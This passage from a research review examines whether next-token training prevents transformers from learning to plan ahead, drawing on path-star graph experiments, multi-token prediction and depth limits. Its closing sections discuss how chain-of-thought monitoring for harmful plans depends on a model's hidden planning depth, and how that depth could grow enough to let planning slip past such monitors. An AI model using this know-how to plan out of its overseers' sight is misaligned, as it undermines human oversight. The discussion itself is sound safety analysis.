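If the shortcut causes the failure, a model should learn more on a graph where the shortcut doesn't work. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a binary tree, where the path branches at every node before the goal, so the previous node never determines the next one. With standard training on graphs with two arms, the models stayed at 50% regardless of how much data they had. On the tree, they improved with more data and with larger networks.

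This supports the diagnosis, but the tree also differs from the star in another way. The last choice before the goal requires only one backward step, the choice before that requires two, and so on, so the network can learn from easy versions of the problem as well as hard ones. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, models that also had to predict tokens further ahead still did better on the tree in most settings, which would be surprising if the cheat were the only problem.

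Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that these easier versions matter more than the cheat. Several small changes to the task, including some that left the cheat available, made it learnable with teacher forcing, at least on small graphs. According to Frydenlund, these changes all let the network learn the backward search in parts.

Frydenlund also doubts that the task measures planning. In one experiment, models had to write down the first and last node of every arm before answering. This requires following each arm to its end but not choosing between arms. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could find all the first nodes and all the last nodes but could not match them up. They seem to have trouble learning to chain several lookups together without writing down the steps in between. Planning often requires this, but so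 do tasks that involve no planning, such as working out who someone's great-grandmother was.

Another result weakens the argument that a single all-or-nothing signal is too little to learn from. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise one huge path-star graph during training instead of reading a new graph in each question. These models learned to find the first node even when it was their only path-finding target. Nagarajan also co-wrote the original paper.

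### From graphs to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the same failure could affect models that learn to write stories. In their example, Alex and Bob are friends who want to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly attacks Alex and loses. As he dies, he reveals that he was a double agent, that the king had ordered the attack, and that he lost on purpose. The story's author must have had this explanation in mind before writing the attack. But a model in training sees the attack and Bob's confession before it has to predict the resolution, so it can learn to predict the resolution by simple deduction. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a model would learn to invent arbitrary conflicts and then resolve them in contrived ways.

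They offer this as speculation and say it would be hard to test. The analogy between the story and the graph is also imperfect. In the path-star task, the losses on the later nodes disappear because the lookup rule predicts those nodes with certainty. A story's conflict and backstory don't fully determine its resolution, so the resolution's tokens keep contributing to training.

A path-star question also specifies the goal, so only one arm is correct, whereas a story prompt usually leaves the ending open. A model can therefore improvise a conflict without making a mistake, as long as it can later find a good resolution. Details that have to prepare for one particular ending, such as signs that Bob is holding back during the fight, are harder to improvise. To predict them well, a model would need some representation of where the story might be going.

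*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies a puzzle closer to this situation, inspired by wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke's writer has to think of "sneakers" before choosing "shoes" and "spies", even though those words come first. In the puzzle, the model has to write two "siblings" followed by the "parent" they share, using family links it learned during training. Any valid new combination counts.

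The cheat is available here too, because a model that has seen both siblings can look up their shared parent. It then has to learn directly which nodes can be siblings, while a model that picked the parent first would need to learn only the links between parents and children. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings but only 5,000 links. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore expect next-token training to need much more data, but not to fail completely. When they trained Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, partly with the teacherless method, its share of valid, new and distinct answers rose almost fivefold on this task and a similar one.

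The advantage was smaller on real text. The researchers trained GPT-2 models to summarise news articles and measured how varied their summaries were at a given level of quality. Teacherless training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied on one of two article collections. On the other, the gain was not always noticeable, and smaller models did not benefit. Summaries leave little room for invention, so this is a weak test of the conjecture about stories.

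*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) reports a larger experiment on ordinary language, with models of 7 billion parameters. Training a model to predict two tokens at a time instead of one did not change its average score on standard multiple-choice tests, and predicting four lowered it a little. Summaries improved slightly. These small differences are at most weak evidence against the idea that next-token training badly damages these models' use of language, because multiple-choice tests require little lookahead and a window of four tokens is far too short to reach a resolution many pages away.

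The most direct evidence on stories comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained small models on simple children's stories. Each model had to write the middle of a story, given its beginning and ending. GPT-4 picked the stories from their new design over those from a model with ordinary next-token training 64% of the time (confidence interval 54% to 74%). The ordinary model often failed to connect its text to the ending. But the two systems also had different architectures and searched for good continuations in different ways, so teacher forcing may not be the reason for the gap.

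Some stories by language models have the kind of flaw that the conjecture predicts. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (2026) notes that models can write text that makes sense locally but neglects or contradicts earlier parts of the story. A model could also do this because it loses track of earlier events, even if it planned them well, so the flaw does not show that the shortcut is the cause.

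### What this implies for models trained on ordinary text

The path-star result shows that a network does not always learn to look ahead when doing so would improve its predictions. GPT-2 large would have predicted the first node far better by working back from the goal, but it did not learn to do this, even on several graphs for which it had enough layers. Pretraining on a large amount of web text did not help.

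Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test larger models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure carries over to everyday text generation. Ordinary text differs from their puzzle in ways that probably make lookahead easier to learn. It contains dependencies of many lengths, from the choice between "a" and "an" to a clue in the first chapter of a novel, so a network can learn short ones before long ones. Words also have meanings that help predict what follows, unlike the puzzle's arbitrary node numbers. And many texts include a plan near the start, such as the list of ingredients in a recipe.

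The researchers also tested a familiar task, adding three-digit numbers. Like the path-star task, addition is easier backwards, because carrying starts from the last digit. GPT-Mini learned from fewer examples with teacherless training than with standard training, and from fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse. They took this as a hint that some cheating occurs in addition too, but could not say exactly what form it takes.

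A model that can write out its reasoning before it answers can also avoid the problem. It can write the path backward as 10, 1, 8 and then give it in the required order, which turns the hard puzzle into the easy reversed one. The failure is therefore only weak evidence about reasoning models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

It also doesn't rule out lookahead without written reasoning, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's early representation of "rabbit". Anthropic had trained that model in other ways after next-token prediction, so this lookahead may not come from next-token prediction alone. But learning to prepare a rhyme is easier than learning to find a path through a shuffled graph. The first line narrows down the possible endings, and a network that has learned which words rhyme can find a candidate without tracing steps back from the end.

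## Training changes that let models learn to look ahead

The path-star failure occurred in one training setup. The model was autoregressive, each prompt contained a new graph, the goal was always at the end of an arm, all the arms had the same length, and only the answer tokens counted towards the loss. Researchers have since changed these conditions one at a time, and several of the changes let ordinary models learn the task, which helps narrow down the cause.

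Frydenlund proved in earlier work that a decoder-only model, the standard kind of autoregressive transformer, can express a solution to the task. The number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the arm's length. Parameters that solve the task therefore exist, and the question is why training doesn't find them.

### Changing what the model sees during training

Frydenlund trained small eight-layer models from scratch on 100 million graphs, generating new ones throughout training so the models could not overfit a fixed set. The models still failed to learn the original task, even on graphs with nine nodes.

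A milder form of teacherless training hid only parts of the correct answer. In the earlier example, where the path is 6, 8, 1, 10, a blank might replace the 8. The network then can't look up the 1 from the 8, but it can still find the 1 by stepping back from the 10, a step it also needs to find the 8. Another version replaced some of the correct nodes with random ones, which made the lookup unreliable. Both versions made small graphs learnable.

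Hiding tokens blocks the cheat, but it also gives the network an easier version of the backward search to train on, so this experiment can't show which of the two matters. Another of Frydenlund's changes separates them. It left the revealed answer intact but let the goal be any node on the arm, instead of always the last one. If the goal is 1, the network needs one backward step to find the 8 instead of two. The cheat still predicts the later nodes as well as before, yet models trained this way learned to solve small graphs with the goal at the end, so having the cheat available is not enough to cause the failure. Training on arms of several lengths also helped.

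These results are fragile. Hu and colleagues had also tried letting the question name any node on the arm, without success. The model learned the task in only 3 of 20 runs when Frydenlund repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the original ones, with a fixed set of training graphs, 100 possible node numbers and the question after the graph. All the methods also worked less well on larger graphs, and no graph in the study had more than five arms or fifteen nodes per arm.

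Some of the difficulty comes from the order of the edges in the prompt. An autoregressive model reads from left to right, so its hidden state at one edge can use only that edge and the ones before it. If the edges are in random order, the model has to learn one rule for joining two edges when the one nearer the start node is listed first, and another when it is listed second. When Frydenlund listed each arm's edges from the start node outwards, while still interleaving edges from different arms, models learned the task with otherwise standard training.

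### Training on the graph as well as the answer

During pretraining, a language model has to predict every token of a text. In the original path-star experiments, the model had to predict only the path and received the list of edges as input. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters by training a 12-layer autoregressive model to predict the whole sequence, including the edges, the start and the goal.

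With up to 50 million training graphs, none repeated, the model wrote the entire path correctly more than 95% of the time on most of the graph shapes tested. An identical model that saw just as many graphs, but was trained with a loss only on the path, did not learn the task, so more data alone doesn't explain the success. The successful model was still trained on next-token prediction with teacher forcing, and the change did not prevent it from using the cheat.

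It is not obvious why predicting the edges helps, since their order is random. Trainin and colleagues suggest that it forces the network to represent the graph's structure, but say the effect needs more study. The list does contain some regularities. For example, every node except the start is at the end of exactly one edge, so a network can improve its predictions by tracking which nodes have already appeared in that position. Learning to match two mentions of the same node may then help it learn to follow edges backwards.

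The model's accuracy rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. Trainin and colleagues think the network learned to follow single edges at the first jump and to combine them into a full backward search at the second. If so, learning the lookup rule behind the cheat first did not stop the network from later learning the real solution. The second jump came earlier in larger models, but the two jumps remained separate.

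The same study trained discrete diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. These models needed far fewer training graphs than the autoregressive models because they learned to fill in the path from the goal back to the start. They lost this advantage when Trainin and colleagues made both kinds of model predict only the first node after the start. The autoregressive models caught up when both kinds had to write the path in reverse. The diffusion models' advantage on this task therefore comes from being able to avoid looking ahead, not from being better at it.

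Masked diffusion models don't always find the easy order, though. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports unstable training on graphs with five arms. The model filled in the path from right to left in a successful run, but in a failed run it guessed from left to right, as an autoregressive model would. Frydenlund found a similar failure in autoregressive models that had to list the nodes of the correct arm, in any order, before answering. The models did not learn to list them backwards, which would have made the task easy.

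### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the loss itself. At each position, the network has to predict the next k tokens instead of only the next one. Each of these predictions comes from its own output layer, called a head, and all the heads share the rest of the network. For a sequence of T tokens, the loss is:

L = −(1/T) × Σₜ (1/k) × Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here t runs over the positions in the sequence, m runs from 1 to k, and pₘ is the probability from the head that predicts m tokens ahead. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. The network still receives the correct earlier tokens as input during training, and it generates text using only the head for the next token.

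On the path 6, 8, 1, 10, a network with k = 2 has to predict both the 8 and the 1 when the path so far contains only the 6. It cannot find the 1 by looking up the edge that leaves 8, because the 8 isn't in the path yet. But it can find the 1 with a single step back from the goal, 10, so the extra prediction provides a training signal for part of the backward search.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang and colleagues found that this one extra token was enough on graphs with two arms of five nodes. A model with 16 million parameters reached 100% accuracy after training on half a million examples, compared with 50% under next-token prediction.

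Multi-token prediction also had an advantage on the binary trees described earlier, so its benefit goes beyond blocking the cheat. Next-token training improved on those trees too, but there are only finitely many trees of a given shape, and Huang and colleagues warn that a large enough model with enough data might memorise them all.

They also tested two problems that don't involve graphs. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of logical conditions all hold. The conditions interact, so the model can't safely choose the first value without considering the others. This table gives accuracy in percent:

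| Tokens predicted at once in training | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 6 | 63.2 | 82.0 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The gain on 3-SAT is very large. The extra heads are not used during generation, so the gain must come from what the network learned and not from additional computation at test time. However, the problems were small, with seven variables each and therefore only 128 possible combinations of values, and the model trained only on these problems. On Countdown, the gain was less than five percentage points.

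### A circuit that works backwards from the goal

To find out what multi-token prediction teaches a network, Huang and colleagues studied a simplified transformer with two layers on the smallest version of the task, which has two arms of three nodes. One of their prompts was:

3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3

The first eight tokens are four edges: 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6. The last two are the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The correct path is 3, 6, 0, and the hard part is to predict the 6. A network trained with k = 2 does this as follows:

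1. In layer 1, the final position, which holds the start node, copies the token just before it. It now has the goal, 0. The same rule applies inside the edge 6→0, so the position holding that 0 copies the 6.
2. In layer 2, the final position searches the edge list for the 0 it has copied, and finds it at the end of the edge 6→0. It has to ignore the other 0 in the prompt, which only states the goal.
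3. It reads the 6 that layer 1 stored there and outputs it.

The network finds the goal's predecessor, which in this small graph is also the correct first step. It never follows the wrong arm or compares the two arms.

A network trained with next-token prediction has the same layers and could use the same circuit, but it doesn't learn to. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call gradient decoupling. With k = 2, the network at the final position also has to predict the node after the 6. That node is the goal, which is always one position back. In the simplified network, the head for this prediction takes its input directly from layer 1, so its loss trains layer 1 to copy the previous token even while layer 2 is untrained. Layer 2 then only has to learn to match two mentions of the same node.

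With next-token prediction, the gradient reaches layer 1 only through layer 2. At the start of training, layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions, so the output is an average of what layer 1 has gathered at each. Layer 1 can improve this average by attending to positions where the answer, 6, might be. But the token just before the final position is always the goal, never the answer, so attending to it makes the prediction worse.

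Huang and colleagues calculate the size of this effect. Suppose layer 1 gives slightly more weight to the previous token at every position. The average change in the probability of the right answer is then proportional to

1/648 − 1/100

The positive term comes from the ninth position and the negative term from the tenth, while the changes at the other positions cancel out on average. The total is negative, so next-token training initially pushes layer 1 away from the copying rule that the circuit depends on.

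The proof applies to a highly simplified network with some of its weights held fixed, and this last calculation describes only the beginning of training. The idealised circuit also solves only the hard step, and it outputs the 6 again when it has to predict the final node.

A larger experiment suggests that the basic idea also works in a standard eight-layer transformer. Huang and colleagues trained one on a million graphs, each with five arms of five nodes. With next-token prediction, it got 97% of the training graphs right but only 20% of new ones, and at the hard step it attended mainly to the start node. With k = 3, it got every graph right and attended mainly to the goal in layers 3 and 4. These attention patterns are consistent with a backward search but do not show each step of it.

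### Graphs stored in the weights

All of these models read a new graph in each prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead trained models to memorise a single path-star graph with as many as 10,000 arms. In some training examples, the model received one node and had to output a neighbour. In others, it received the node at the end of an arm and had to write the path to it from the start node. The researchers used three quarters of the arms for the path examples and tested the model on the rest. The model had therefore trained on every edge of the test arms, but never on their full paths.

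On graphs with about 50,000 nodes, models predicted the first node of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, while random guessing would be right about once in 10,000 attempts. When the same researchers put small graphs in the prompt, models failed as they had in the original experiments.

The better explanation is how the models stored the graph. Another possible explanation is that the cheat is harder to learn when the edges are in memory, which would give the network more time to learn the backward search from the later nodes. In that case, the network should learn the nodes nearest the goal first, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues found no such order. The models also didn't need the later nodes as training targets.

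A network represents each node u by a vector Φ(u), called its embedding. If the network uses associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary labels and a separate weight matrix W records which nodes are neighbours:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The score is high only when an edge connects u and v. To get from the end of an arm to its first node, the network must do many of these lookups in a row, which is hard to learn without a training target for each step.

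In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves contain the information:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Nodes that are close together in the graph have similar embeddings, even if they never appeared together in training. If the nodes of each arm form a cluster, the network can find the first step by choosing the neighbour of the start whose embedding is most similar to the goal's. This takes one comparison instead of a long chain of lookups.

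In the trained models' embeddings, the node at the end of an arm was more similar to the first node of its own arm than to the first nodes of other arms, including on arms that the researchers had kept out of the path examples. Models trained only on individual edges showed the same pattern. When the researchers froze the embeddings so that they could not form clusters, models failed to find the first node.

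Nobody has fully explained why networks store graphs geometrically. On very small graphs, a wide network could learn associative memory in two training steps, while geometric memory took about a hundred. Geometric memory doesn't save much space either, so neither speed nor compactness explains it. In a simpler two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace it to training's tendency to favour a graph's large-scale structure over its details.

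The result shows that next-token training can teach a model to choose the right first step towards a distant goal. The model may not work through the steps in between, because it can choose the first step by its similarity to the goal. On the large graphs, models failed unless they memorised each edge in both directions. It is unclear how far the result extends to ordinary language, where facts are much less regular than edges in a graph. Models also store the sounds of words in their weights, which may be one reason they can prepare a rhyme more easily than a path through a new graph.

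### Latent lookahead training

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, had a model do extra computation before choosing a token. The model feeds its last hidden state back in as if it were the next input, and repeats this several times. They trained the first of these hidden states to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after it, and so on. The states can all influence one another, so the model can revise its prediction of the next token in light of the later ones before it outputs only that next token.

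With this method, a two-layer model solved 35.5% of standard 9×9 Sudoku puzzles, compared with 12.5% for ordinary next-token training. A model with the same number of extra input positions, but not trained to predict later tokens there, also solved 12.5%. On 4×4 puzzles, the method reached 93.5%, compared with 80% for an ordinary model with 32 layers. The improvement on mazes was small, from 18.5% to 21.5%.

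The method was less successful with pretrained language models. When Noci and colleagues used it to fine-tune two models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, the results on mathematics and logic problems were about the same as with ordinary training. The models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead.

### What is left of the claim against next-token prediction

Next-token prediction with teacher forcing can sometimes teach a model to look ahead. Models have learned path-star tasks this way, even when the cheat was available. The original experiments combined several conditions that make the backward search hard to learn, and changing just one of them can be enough for a model to learn it.

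The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that next-token training can miss a solution the network is able to represent and can be very inefficient even when it succeeds. A model trained to predict one extra token solved a small path-star task with half a million examples, whereas the autoregressive models that learned from the edge list were allowed up to 50 million. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and graphs.

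Frydenlund argues that the failure should matter little for more complex tasks, since minor changes make the path-star task learnable. This claim goes further than the evidence supports, because none of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the graphs grew.

Pretraining on ordinary text requires the model to predict the whole text, which is one of the conditions that helped models learn to look ahead. Fine-tuning often lacks this condition because developers commonly compute the loss only on the answer. A model could therefore learn some lookahead during pretraining but fail to learn a new kind when fine-tuned on questions and answers.

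## How many steps a model can look ahead in one forward pass

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which must limit how far ahead a model can look before it writes a token. This limit is very high according to proofs about what a network could compute, but only a handful of steps in tests of trained models.

Studies count lookahead steps differently. Below, a problem's depth is the number of edges between the start and the goal, so the path 6, 8, 1, 10 has depth 3. Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms have five nodes, including the start, and therefore have depth 4.

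### Why layers limit lookahead

When a network traces a path back from the goal, each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. A network that makes one lookup per layer therefore runs out of layers on a long path.

But attention works at every position at once, which allows a much faster method. Suppose that eight edges lead from A to I through B, C, D and so on. After reading the edges, the network has stored B at A's position, C at B's position, and so on down the path. It can then merge these short paths into longer ones:

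1. A's position copies what B's position holds, which is C. In the same layer, C's position gets E, E's gets G and G's gets I.
2. A's position now points to C, so it copies E from there. E's position copies I from G's.
3. A's position copies I from E's.

Each merge doubles the distance, so n merging layers can cover 2ⁿ edges. A path of depth 20 needs only five.

Doubling is probably close to the best possible. A similar problem in parallel computing is how many machines can together determine whether two nodes of a graph are connected. As *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) explains, every known method for sparse graphs within the relevant memory limits needs a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the graph's size, and researchers conjecture that no faster method exists. If so, the number of layers a transformer needs must grow in a similar way.

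Even a logarithmic limit allows a model to handle large graphs. According to a theorem in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), some transformer with d layers can solve the connection problem on every graph with up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes. That is 256 nodes for 36 layers, the number in GPT-2 large, and about a million for 60 layers. The theorem applies to transformers in which some attention heads can read later tokens as well as earlier ones, which an ordinary autoregressive model can't do.

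### Path merging in trained networks

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) found that small transformers can learn to merge paths. They trained each network to name the next node on a path between a start and a goal in a given graph. Unlike path-star graphs, these graphs could branch anywhere, and some had several correct paths.

Performance depended heavily on the training graphs. In randomly generated graphs the goal was usually one or two edges away, and a network trained on them did badly even at depth 5. The researchers then built a set with equal numbers of problems at every depth up to 20 and removed patterns that would let a network guess the answer. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these graphs was almost perfect at every depth, which it could not have achieved by moving one edge per layer.

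To see how such networks worked, Saparov and colleagues changed one attention weight at a time and noted which changes lowered the score of the network's answer. For each of those weights, they altered parts of the input to find what information it depended on. They then combined these operations and checked whether a chain of merges connected every node on the correct path to the output. They found such a chain for almost all the graphs they examined, but not in an untrained network. Because the graphs branch, each node's position has to hold a set of reachable nodes instead of a single one.

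The networks did not always merge the largest sets available. They had more layers than they needed, so training did not require it. This may be why a network trained only on depths up to 12 could also solve depths 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

When the researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points, the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Bigger networks did not reliably need less training. Networks that could write out their search one node at a time needed only three or four layers, but they also struggled as the graphs grew.

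Saparov and colleagues conclude that larger models with standard training will not learn to search robustly. This is a strong conclusion to draw from such small networks, and they acknowledge that much larger ones might behave differently. Most of their networks could also read the edge list in both directions, although autoregressive versions had the same difficulty with larger graphs.

### What extra layers add in theory

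Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved how far a network with k layers can look ahead while it writes out a depth-first search. This kind of search follows one branch until it hits a dead end, then backs up and tries another. Two layers are enough for the basic search. With more layers, the network can check before each move whether any unvisited neighbour leads to the goal within a certain distance. Counted from the current node, that distance is

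L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

for any k of at least 3. The layers divide the work as follows:

1. Layer 1 stores the two ends of each edge together.
2. Layer 2 records which nodes lie one step beyond each end.
3. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that distance by merging.
4. The last layer looks for an unvisited neighbour that can reach the goal, and otherwise continues the ordinary search.

The extra 1 in the formula is the edge from the current node to its neighbour. Five layers give a horizon of 5, and eight layers give 33. A neighbour that passes the check leads to the goal, but perhaps not by the shortest route.

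The construction assumes that attention covers the whole prompt in both directions and that the width of the network's vectors grows in proportion to the number of nodes. It also uses a simplified form of attention, and Ma and Sojoudi chose the weights by hand. A language model has a fixed width and must learn its weights through training.

The paper's result about learning covers only the two-layer network, which does the basic search without looking ahead, and training adjusts only part of the second layer. The training data consist of correct written searches on one shape of graph, with the node labels shuffled in every possible way. Ma and Sojoudi proved that gradient descent, in an idealised continuous form and from a suitable starting point, then learns a search that works on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the network eventually chose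 a valid move in all 64,325 test situations. The proof does not show that training would find the layers that double the horizon.

### Training on one depth at a time

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis asked how much lookahead a model can learn without easier problems to start from. They went back to path-star graphs and trained each model on a single depth. The only target was the first node after the start, which the model had to give without writing any reasoning first.

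Guessing works more often on graphs with fewer arms, so the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score, where d is the number of arms:

skill = (accuracy − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. Each model was tested on graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms, and counted as capable at a given depth if it clearly beat chance for at least one of these arm counts. Testing began at depth 3, because at depth 2 the answer is simply the node next to the goal.

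| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
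| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer, which had eight layers, solved depth 3 perfectly with up to five arms but did no better than chance at depth 4 with any number of arms. Neither increasing it to 16 or 32 layers nor making it wider helped. This agrees with the original path-star experiments, which found complete failure but never tested a depth below 4.

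Larger models handled extra arms much better than extra depth. Qwen 2.5-7B solved graphs of depth 3 with ten arms, which the small transformer could not, but it also failed at depth 4. The number of nodes doesn't explain this, since GPT-4o failed on a 13-node graph of depth 6 with two arms but solved 31-node graphs of depth 3 with ten arms.

OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it with its hidden reasoning turned off. Without examples, it reached depth 5. With three examples, its average skill was 0.82 at depth 5 and 0.63 at depth 6, and by depth 8 it did no better than chance. The 7 in the table is therefore the greatest depth at which it beat chance, though it was not reliably correct there.

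During training, a model first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which gave it the accuracy of a random guess. It then either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or stayed at that level. One would expect such a jump if a partly correct method earns no reward. When the small transformer got stuck, it began memorising its training graphs.

### How the models found the first node

Xu and colleagues looked at where the small transformer attended just before answering. If it attended evenly to all edges of a graph with d arms, the correct arm would receive 1/d of the attention. The share was much higher on graphs with three or more arms that the model had learned to solve, and about 1/d on graphs it had not learned to solve. With four or five arms, the lower layers attended to the goal and higher layers to nodes closer and closer to the start, which suggests that the network traces the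 path backwards. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not change the attention to see whether the answer changed.

Graphs with two arms were an exception. The network solved them at depth 3 while dividing its attention about equally between the arms. It may have followed one arm forwards and chosen the other if the goal wasn't there.

The language models' mistakes also suggest a backward search. When the researchers tested fine-tuned models on graphs deeper than those they had trained on, many of the wrong answers were nodes further along the correct arm. On the path 6, 8, 1, 10, this would mean answering 1 instead of 8. A model that makes this mistake has found the right arm but stopped before it got back to the start. Such mistakes made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors but a smaller share of the errors in more capable models.

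### Discovering a strategy and executing one

A six-layer network handled depth 20 in one study, while a 32-layer network failed at depth 4 in another. Xu and colleagues explain this difference by distinguishing between discovering a strategy and executing one. Training on graphs of mixed depths lets a network learn a single backward step on easy graphs and then extend it to harder ones. When every training graph has the same depth, the network gets no useful signal until all of the steps work together.

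No model learned depth 6, 7 or 8 when trained directly on those depths, but the best models fine-tuned only on depth 5 beat chance on graphs up to depth 8. They could therefore execute a search at depths where they had been unable to discover it through training.

Writing out the steps removes most of the difficulty. When the researchers trained the language models to write the path backwards from the goal, all of them were almost perfect even at depth 20, the greatest depth tested, and training took only about 20 updates. The researchers also trained the small transformer to write the path, then deleted the written steps one by one during training. It learned to solve depth 6 with two arms in a single forward pass, twice the depth it had learned by itself. It still failed at depth 7, and with three or more arms it got no further than before.

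Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved a similar result for a related task, in which the network must take k steps in a row, each combining a link given in the prompt with one learned during training. For example, to work out when John plays from "John plays quarterback" and "The football game is on Sunday", it must have learned that a quarterback plays football. They showed that when k is a power of two, a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can take all k steps by merging paths as described above.

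For a broad class of learning methods that researchers use as a stand-in for gradient descent, the examples or computation needed to learn the k-step task from k-step problems alone grow exponentially with k. If the training data also include problems with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, the requirement grows only as a power of k. Wang and colleagues proved the second result for a simplified transformer with some weights fixed. A standard transformer they trained on 100,000 examples learned the four-step task from a mixture of one-, two- and four-step problems but not from four-step problems alone. These results fit Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that the first node is hard to learn on its own.

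Training on harder problems does not always help, though. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer with L layers that can decide whether two nodes are connected if no shortest path in the graph is longer than 3^L. The network learned a correct algorithm from graphs within this limit, but training on graphs beyond it pushed the network towards a crude rule based on how many edges each node has.

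The distinction between discovery and execution is convincing, but it may not account for the whole gap between the two studies, because Saparov and colleagues trained their network on thousands of times as many graphs and let it read the edge list in both directions. The exact ceilings are also uncertain. At depth 5, Qwen 3-32B succeeded with four and five arms but not with two or three, and GPT-4o failed only with four. More arms should not make the problem easier, so whether a training run finds the strategy seems to be partly luck. More runs might raise some of the ceilings by a step.

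GPT-5.4's score does not clearly measure discovery either, because the model was not trained on a single fixed depth and nobody outside OpenAI knows what related problems it saw in training. Xu and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound on what the model could discover, since fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting in the other models they tested.

### What the ceiling means for hidden planning

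Some AI developers monitor the text a model writes before its answer for signs of harmful plans. This works best if the model cannot carry out a long plan without writing it down. Xu and colleagues argue that their results support this monitoring, since even large models seem to need written steps for deep planning.

They also caution that path-star graphs offer no partial clues, whereas real problems such as writing code often do, and these clues might help a model discover deeper strategies. They could not fine-tune the strongest models, and cost limited GPT-4o's training set to 100 graphs. They do not claim that deeper planning in a forward pass is impossible.

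Training a model to reason more briefly might also teach it to plan further without writing its steps down, since deleting written steps during training took the small transformer past the depth it could discover on its own. The ceiling applies to the number of steps a model has to compute, not the distance to the goal. As described earlier, models that had memorised a huge path-star graph could choose the right first step in what may have been a single comparison, so a model may need few hidden steps in a situation it knows well. A harmful plan may also need only a few steps.

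The limit could also change if developers build models differently. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to track this. The method breaks a network's computation into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and finds the longest chain of operations between two points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the chain has at most 11,662 operations.

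That figure is an upper limit on what the design allows, and it does not show how many planning steps the model has learned. One step along a path takes many elementary operations, and the path-star results suggest that training leaves much of the available depth unused. The measure is more useful for comparing designs. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) report in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, and that none of those that reason in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 on their slightly different version of the measure.

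Two kinds of design could increase depth much faster. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. A latent-reasoning model feeds its hidden states back in as input instead of writing tokens, so its depth grows with each reasoning step. Diffusion models, which produce text over many rounds, are harder to classify. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the depth bound for Google's DiffusionGemma is 28.6 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people cannot interpret the information passed between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

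OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, and think greater depth may be part of the reason, though the cause is unclear. Doubling the depth could greatly increase how far a model can look ahead, or barely change it. If a model merges paths, twice as many merging layers would square the distance it can cover. But the small transformer gained nothing from four times as many layers, because it never learned a strategy that used them.

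## Planning in written reasoning

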